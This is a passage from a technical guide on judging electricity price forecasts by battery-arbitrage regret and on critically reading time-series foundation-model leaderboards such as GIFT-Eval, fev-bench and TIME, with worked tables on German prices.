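1. Name the user and the summary the user needs, such as the mean, and score it with a consistent metric in euros.
2. Divide that error by the error of the best naive forecast on the same days.
3. Add one diagnostic tied to the decision. For a risk-neutral battery owner, this can be the daily rank correlation between forecast and actual prices. For a cautious owner, it should be a score for the forecast of the profit itself.
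4. Compute regret in several settings that the user might face, varying the battery's duration and the costs. The simulated user should always take the best action under the forecast.
5. Attach an uncertainty range to every difference between models, based on whole days.

Weron and Maciejowska's German results show why a cautious battery owner needs a different diagnostic. The method with the lowest CRPS for hourly prices treated the hours as independent. At a cost of €40 per trade, it captured 81.0% of the perfect-foresight profit, compared with 85.5% for a method that keeps the links between hours. The method that earned more had the lower CRPS for forecasts of battery profit, 14.3 against 16.1.

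The evaluator can estimate the uncertainty range with a block bootstrap. They compute the difference between the two models for each day, draw whole weeks at random with replacement until the sample is as long as the test, and recalculate the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range. Drawing whole weeks preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring days. Very heavy tails distort this range, as they do significance tests.

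Here is the table filled in with invented figures for a 365-day test. A firm already uses one model and is considering a new one. Regret is in euros per day for each megawatt-hour of battery capacity:

| | Naive | Current model | New model | New minus current (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (€/MWh) | 42.0 | 24.0 | 22.8 | −1.2 (−2.1 to −0.4) |
| RMSE relative to naive | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.54 | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |
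| Daily rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 (0.00 to +0.02) |
| Regret, one-hour battery, no cost | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 | +0.6 (−0.9 to +2.1) |
| Regret, one-hour battery, €25 cost | 18.5 | 8.2 | 7.9 | −0.3 (−1.6 to +1.0) |
| Regret, two-hour battery, no cost | 17.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.1) |
| Regret, four-hour battery, no cost | 13.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) |

The new model is more accurate and clearly better for the longer batteries. For the one-hour battery without costs, it lost €219 more than the other model over the year for each megawatt-hour of capacity, but the range for that difference includes zero. If five days accounted for €327 of extra losses, the new model would be €108 ahead over the other 360. The losses on those five days would still belong in the total, but five days are too few to establish which model is better for this battery.

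The firm should therefore switch if it owns or expects to buy two-hour or four-hour batteries. If it has only a one-hour battery, the test shows no clear financial reason to switch, but the lower RMSE can serve as a tiebreaker if the new model costs no more to run.

Other disagreements between the rows call for different conclusions:

- If a model has the lower error but a clearly higher regret in the user's only setting, that user should choose the other model. Before that, the evaluator should check that the simulated user takes the best action under the forecast. The conclusion doesn't carry over to other users.
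- If a model has the lower regret in one setting and a higher error everywhere else, its advantage may be like that of forecast C. A user whose plans could change should avoid it.
- If a cautious user's most profitable model often misses its own stated profit levels, its profit came partly from risks the user didn't mean to take. The user should reject it or recalibrate it first.
- If the naive forecast has a large error but little regret, the decision is easy, and a better model can't earn much more.

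If the range in every row includes zero, the test doesn't show which model is better. The user can then keep the cheaper model, or average the two forecasts and test the average in the same way.

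## Reading a forecasting leaderboard

A firm that needs price forecasts can consult a public leaderboard before testing any models itself. Several leaderboards now rank dozens of general forecasting models on data from many fields. Most entries are foundation models used zero-shot, which means they forecast a new series from its history without being trained on it. How well a ranking predicts a model's performance on tomorrow's electricity prices depends on how the organisers built it.

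### Three large benchmarks

GIFT-Eval, the leaderboard of Salesforce's AI research group, covers 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven fields, including sales, transport, energy and cloud computing (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, *GIFT-Eval*, 2024). It has 97 tasks, each combining a dataset, a frequency and a forecast horizon. The last tenth of each dataset is the test period. Many datasets have three horizons, with the longer two 10 and 15 times the shortest. The longest common horizon is 720 steps, which would be 30 days for hourly data, while a day-ahead bidder needs a forecast for one day.

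For each task, Aksu and colleagues divide a model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier (usually a day earlier for hourly data). They then rank the models by CRPS on each task and average each model's ranks across the 97 tasks. The leaderboard has also offered a ranking by MASE since August 2025, according to the project's code page, Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*.

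*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a rival benchmark from Amazon researchers, has 100 tasks from 96 datasets and mostly avoids repeating a dataset at several horizons. Each task has up to 20 test windows. Point forecasts are scored with MASE, and quantile forecasts with a scaled pinball loss averaged over the nine levels from 10% to 90%.

The third benchmark, TIME, is meant to avoid old data. In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They score MASE and CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean over tasks.

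Here are the three next to EnergyBench, the live benchmark for energy data that Genov and colleagues run:

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME | EnergyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and price data | 2,036 energy series of all kinds | 5 electricity price series | 5 electricity price series, plus oil, cryptocurrency and other prices | Day-ahead prices in 6 zones |
| Inputs besides past values | None | In 46 tasks, including all 5 on electricity prices | None | Yes, as they stood at 11:30am |
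| Main scores | Average rank on CRPS or MASE | Win rate and skill score | Error relative to naive | Error relative to naive |
| Protection against leakage | Developers declare overlap | Developers declare overlap, organisers replace the affected scores | Mostly new datasets | Outcomes don't exist yet |

### From a hundred errors to one rank

Averaging ranks is the same as counting wins. If a model's average rank among $M$ models is $\bar{r}$ and there are no ties, the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins is

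$$W = \frac{M - \bar{r}}{M - 1}$$

Shchur and colleagues call this the win rate. It ignores the size of each win, so they also report a skill score. Write $E_r$ for the model's error on task $r$, $E_r^{\text{naive}}$ for the seasonal naive error and $R$ for the number of tasks:

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/R}$$

A skill score of 30% means that the model's error is typically 30% below the naive one. Two invented models on four tasks show how the measures can disagree:

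| Error relative to naive | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | **0.68** | 0.70 |
| Shop sales | **0.78** | 0.80 |
| Hospital admissions | **0.58** | 0.60 |
| Electricity prices | 0.90 | **0.60** |
| Win rate | **75%** | 25% |
| Skill score | 27% | **33%** |

A wins three tasks by a hair and loses the fourth badly. A price forecaster should obviously choose B.

Win rates also depend on which other models are entered. Suppose a developer submits three versions of a third model, with relative errors of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on prices and 0.95 on everything else. A's average rank drops from 1.25 to 2.00, because all three versions beat it on prices, while B's stays at 1.75. B now leads, although the forecasts from A and B haven't changed. The skill score avoids this problem because it compares each model only with the naive forecast.

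Real results show the same kind of disagreement. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval tables, a neural network called PatchTST had the best average rank (5.72), Crossformer won the most tasks (16 of 97), and the largest version of Salesforce's own model, Moirai, finished in the top two most often (24 times). Qiao and colleagues found that their ranking changed when they averaged over individual series instead of tasks, and they consider the right level of averaging an open question.

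### How little of the ranking is about prices

In fev-bench, the five electricity price series carry 5% of the weight. If a model halved its error on all five and nothing else changed, its overall error relative to the naive forecast would fall by only 3.4%, since $0.5^{0.05} \approx 0.966$. A developer who wants to climb the leaderboard would gain more by improving forecasts of the other series. GIFT-Eval breaks down results by field, including energy and economics, but doesn't separate out prices, so readers can't tell from that breakdown how much prices count.

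The five electricity price series in fev-bench come from the public data of Lago and colleagues, and cover Belgium, France, Germany, the Nordic market and PJM in the United States. TIME's five electricity price series are also 52,416 hours long and are almost certainly the same data, so the two benchmarks don't provide independent evidence about electricity prices. The prices also predate the energy crisis, quarter-hourly auctions and the recent growth in solar power. fev-bench tests 20 days per market and TIME's day-ahead task covers 105 days, both far short of the year that Lago and colleagues recommend.

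The metrics also poorly suit anyone exposed to price spikes. None of the three headline rankings uses squared error, so none directly rewards a good forecast of the mean. The pinball loss in fev-bench covers quantiles only up to 90%, so identifying a 5% risk of a spike doesn't improve a model's score.

Qiao and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own scores. In one of their examples, a forecast by Google's TimesFM-2.5 has a MASE of 0.662, which looks good, but misses the spikes in the series altogether. They found that foundation models tend to produce nearly flat lines on very variable series, and that these can score well. They recommend looking at plots of the forecasts as well as at the ranking, which is sensible and takes an afternoon for a single market.

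Data cleaning can also remove spikes. TIME's automatic filter replaces any value more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median with the previous valid value. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. Qiao and colleagues chose nine to keep genuine spikes. But if the local median is €90 and the interquartile range is €40, the upper limit is €450, and the filter would have replaced the €747.10 price reached in Germany in June 2026.

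### Missing inputs

GIFT-Eval and TIME give the models only past values, without the demand, wind and solar forecasts that a bidder has. This makes the problem harder and less relevant to bidders, and it means the benchmarks don't penalize a model for ignoring wind forecasts.

Shchur and colleagues measured how much extra inputs help by running the same models with and without them on 42 tasks. The skill score of Amazon's Chronos-2 rose from 40.9% to 47.0%, and that of TabPFN-TS, a model that treats forecasting as filling in a table, rose from 34.1% to 42.5%. These gains correspond to error reductions of about 10% and 13%. Most of the foundation models they tested can't use such inputs.

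More inputs don't always help, however. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, reports the same experiment on 30 fev-bench tasks with inputs known in advance. The model did worse with the inputs on 11 of the 30 tasks. The largest loss, 15%, came on a quarter-hourly electricity series with weather data, which is close to a power trader's use. A user has to test whether a model makes good use of the inputs in the market in question, because a feature list only shows that the model accepts them.

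### Test data in the training data

A developer may have trained a foundation model on the same series that a benchmark uses to test it. Aksu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai partly overlapped with the GIFT-Eval benchmark. They published a separate training collection that does not overlap with GIFT-Eval and retrained Moirai on it. Since August 2025, developers submitting a model to the leaderboard have had to declare whether its training data included test data. The leaderboard labels a model zero-shot only if its developer used neither the test data nor the training part of any GIFT-Eval dataset to train it.

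Qiao and colleagues argue that overlap is harder to detect in time series than in text, because numbers have no recognisable content and copies of a dataset circulate under different names. They therefore collected new datasets for their benchmark, TIME. Shchur and colleagues reply that nothing prevents developers from training on those datasets too, so TIME will also come to rely on declarations. They regard automatic detection as an unsolved research problem and declarations as the only practical option for a public benchmark.

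On tasks where a developer declares overlap, they take the unusual step of replacing the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model with no overlap. Excluding the task for that model alone would mean scoring models on different tasks, and excluding it for everyone would shrink the benchmark with each submission. To check whether the rule matters, they dropped the ten affected tasks and left out Moirai-2.0, which had too much overlap. The order of the other models stayed the same.

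Moirai-2.0 has declared overlap on 28 of the 100 tasks, so the rule replaces its scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. This makes it hard to interpret the similarity between their win rates on the quantile score, 67.4% for Moirai-2.0 and 67.0% for Chronos-Bolt. Declaring overlap also helps a model on any task where it would have done worse than Chronos-Bolt. Developers don't have to declare training on the same data at another frequency, so a model trained on daily averages of the German test prices would count as having no overlap.

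### Forecasts made before the outcome

Live benchmarks prevent the problem. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that accepts a forecast only if the outcome doesn't exist yet. The platform covers 186 energy series and has collected more than 3.9 million forecast values. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) presents a similar system that scores a model only on tasks issued after the model joined. FUTURE-TS's *Future-only ranking*, an early preview with 47 models, uses only outcomes that were unavailable when the developer froze the model. It rejects entries without a statement of their training data.

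Shchur and colleagues object that live tests are too slow for developing models, because researchers must wait months for the outcomes. They see static and live benchmarks as complementary. The objection is weaker for day-ahead prices, where each outcome is known within hours, but a live test still needs about a year to cover all seasons. EnergyBench hasn't been running that long yet.

A live test also doesn't fix the other gaps. Even if a model forecasts 186 energy series before their values are known, its score is little help in judging a bid at noon if the model had no wind forecasts and the test used the wrong horizon.

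### Many entries, small leads

The best of many entries looks better than it is, just as the best of many settings does in a backtest. If 47 models were equally good and their scores independent, the winner would on average beat the mean score by about 2.2 standard deviations through luck alone. Real entries are less independent because many are versions of the same model, and the FUTURE-TS list includes nine versions of Moirai and six of Chronos. A developer who enters several sizes of a model has several chances to finish first, and can then advertise the one that did.

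*Toto 2.0* (2026), a report on the software company Datadog's models, shows three sizes of Toto 2.0 in the top three places on TIME. The largest leads on CRPS, but a much smaller one leads on MASE, although larger versions usually do better. This exception may be due to chance, and a user who chose a size by its MASE on TIME would be relying partly on luck.

Organisers often have their own models on the leaderboard. Salesforce develops Moirai, Amazon develops Chronos, and two of TIME's authors disclose that they work at Datadog. I would not read too much into this, since there is little evidence of favouritism. PatchTST, not Moirai, had the best average rank in the first GIFT-Eval results, and Chronos-2 was first on fev-bench but also among the top three in TIME's first results. Still, it is a reason to want the same result from more than one organiser.

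Critics doubt that many published leads are real. Brigato and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2026 paper, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. Qiao and colleagues cite it among studies that exposed badly designed tests and series that may not be forecastable. Shchur and colleagues cite related work by Roque and colleagues on cherry-picked datasets, and accept that small gains can vanish or reverse after a slight change in what a benchmark includes.

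In response, they measure that sensitivity with a bootstrap that redraws the tasks 1,000 times and gives a 95% range for each comparison between two models. Chronos-2's lead over every other model holds up. The bootstrap doesn't separate TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, in second and third place. On MASE, one has the higher win rate (77.0% against 76.1%) and the other the higher skill score (30.2% against 30.0%). Giving every field equal weight hardly changes the order. FUTURE-TS groups indistinguishable models into tiers, and its fourth tier runs from fourth place to tenth.

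These ranges describe how results would vary with a different mix of tasks, but not the uncertainty within one market. Suppose one model's daily MAE on German prices averages €0.50 less than another's, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of €2.50. Over fev-bench's 20 days, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is 0.89, which is no evidence of a difference. Over a year, it would be 3.82. Elashhab and colleagues compared six neural networks on German prices for all of 2024 and also found that the strongest models often differed little.

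### General models on day-ahead prices

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) reviews the first tests of foundation models on electricity prices, which were disappointing. In 2025, Hornek and colleagues tested six foundation models on 2024 prices in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. None significantly beat MSTL, a simple method that splits a series into a trend and repeating daily and weekly patterns, but the models received only past prices. Marchesi and colleagues found that Moirai without extra training was generally less accurate than a specialised neural network in four European zones. A study of Singapore prices reported errors up to 37.4% lower than those of its benchmarks, but it measured them with MAPE and used no model designed for electricity prices.

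Lipiecki and Weron ran a much longer test, from 2021 to 2025, in Germany, Poland and Spain. They compared nine versions of foundation models with two specialised benchmarks. One was LEAR, the regression from Lago and colleagues' guidelines, and the other was a neural network that they retrained every day to predict the parameters of a flexible distribution for each hour. Models that could use additional inputs received forecasts of demand and renewable output as well as fuel and carbon prices.

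Each forecast then ran a battery of one megawatt-hour that loses about 10% of the energy per cycle and costs €25 per cycle to operate. With unlimited bids, the battery trades at any price whenever the forecast profit is positive. In the other strategies, quantile forecasts set price limits, and narrower intervals mean stricter limits. These are the main German results, with profits in euros over the five years:

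| Model | MAE (€/MWh) | CRPS | Profit, unlimited bids | Profit, 90% intervals | Profit, 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | **12.59** | **9.15** | 131,919 | 121,026 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 9.33 | **132,716** | **125,903** | 85,416 |
| Specialised neural network | 14.58 | 10.70 | 130,434 | 122,825 | **86,123** |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 12.23 | 128,843 | 115,036 | 74,324 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 11.80 | 129,689 | 122,257 | 85,528 |
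| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 14.26 | 124,305 | 98,639 | 56,884 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 16.20 | 121,823 | 115,909 | 72,350 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 | 143,474 | | |

The TabPFN models, from Prior Labs, have the strongest statistical results. They learned to infer relationships from tables of examples by training on artificial datasets. Here the table covers about four years of past days, with the inputs in the columns and the price as the value to predict. All three TabPFN versions beat the specialised network significantly in all three countries, on MAE, squared error and CRPS. The other foundation models did so only in Poland, if at all.

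The TabPFN models never trained on real series, so contamination can't explain this win. It doesn't seem to have helped Chronos-2 much either. A version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial data had a lower German MAE than the standard version (€15.77 against €16.13) and a slightly higher Spanish MAE. Lipiecki and Weron left out PriceFM, a model built for European electricity prices, because its training data run through 2024 and would have covered most of the test period.

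TabPFN-3 had a 14% lower MAE than the specialised network in Germany but earned only 1.1% more with unlimited bids, or about €300 a year. Most of the available profit is easy to capture, and even Moirai-2, which had the largest error, earned 85% of it. TabPFN-3's regret was 11% lower than the specialised network's (€11,555 against €13,040), which is close to the improvement in MAE. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between low MAE and high profit from unlimited bids is 0.87.

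With price limits, the ranking changes. The specialised network earned more than TabPFN-3 at all five interval levels in Germany, and at the two strictest levels it earned the most of any model in all three countries. This does not establish that it is the better model for a cautious owner, because quantile strategies like this one can reward wide intervals. With 80% intervals in Germany, the specialised network traded on 1,346 of 1,826 days, more often than TabPFN-3, and this may account for much of its lead.

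Lipiecki and Weron use the median as the point forecast, even for RMSE and for choosing when to trade, where the mean would be appropriate. Their German wind and solar forecasts may have been issued after the auction, which would give models that use such inputs an advantage over Moirai-2, which doesn't. They give no uncertainty ranges for the profits and warn against reading much into small gaps.

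### What a leaderboard is good for

Chronos-2 appears in enough rankings to show how well a leading place in one predicts a model's place in others. One of them, *QuitoBench* (2026), ranks models by squared error within eight groups of series. Crossformer, a neural network that needs training on each dataset, was the best deep-learning model in every group.

| Ranking | Place of Chronos-2 |
|---|---|
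| fev-bench, win rate | 1st of 21 |
| TIME, CRPS rank, after Toto 2.0 entered | 4th |
| FUTURE-TS | 5th of 47 |
| *QuitoBench*, one of the eight groups | 4th |
| Lipiecki and Weron, MAE on German prices | 8th of 11 |

The model is reliably near the top among general models on general data. On German prices it also beat TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2, which supports its ranking as a good foundation model, but it did worse than LEAR, a linear regression. The leaderboards couldn't show that a specialised model, or a foundation model that makes better use of inputs, would do better.

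A leaderboard is useful for drawing up a shortlist of three or four models and ruling out those that do badly everywhere. It can also include running times and failures, as Shchur and colleagues' does. For 100 series, Chronos-2 typically needs 0.8 seconds, compared with 109 for TabPFN-TS and 829 for a neural network trained from scratch. Users should then backtest the shortlisted models on their own market, alongside a specialised model and the best naive forecast.

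These are the questions to ask of any published ranking, including one in a vendor's brochure:

1. How many of the series are prices from a market like the user's, and do they include recent years?
2. Which summary does the metric reward, and is it the one the user needs?
3. Did the models receive the inputs that a bidder has at gate closure, and nothing later?
4. Could the developer have trained on the test data, and does the answer rest on anything besides the developer's word?
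5. Does the table include a specialised model and a strong naive forecast, or only other general models?
6. How many models and versions entered, and did the organiser enter one?
7. Would the order survive another way of averaging, or the removal of a few tasks?
8. How large is the lead on the user's kind of series, and does its uncertainty range, based on whole days, exclude zero?
9. What would the lead earn in the user's own decision, after costs? TabPFN-3 isn't free for commercial use, so a German battery owner would have to set its licence fee against about €300 a year per megawatt-hour. TabPFN-2, which has no such restriction, earned almost as much.
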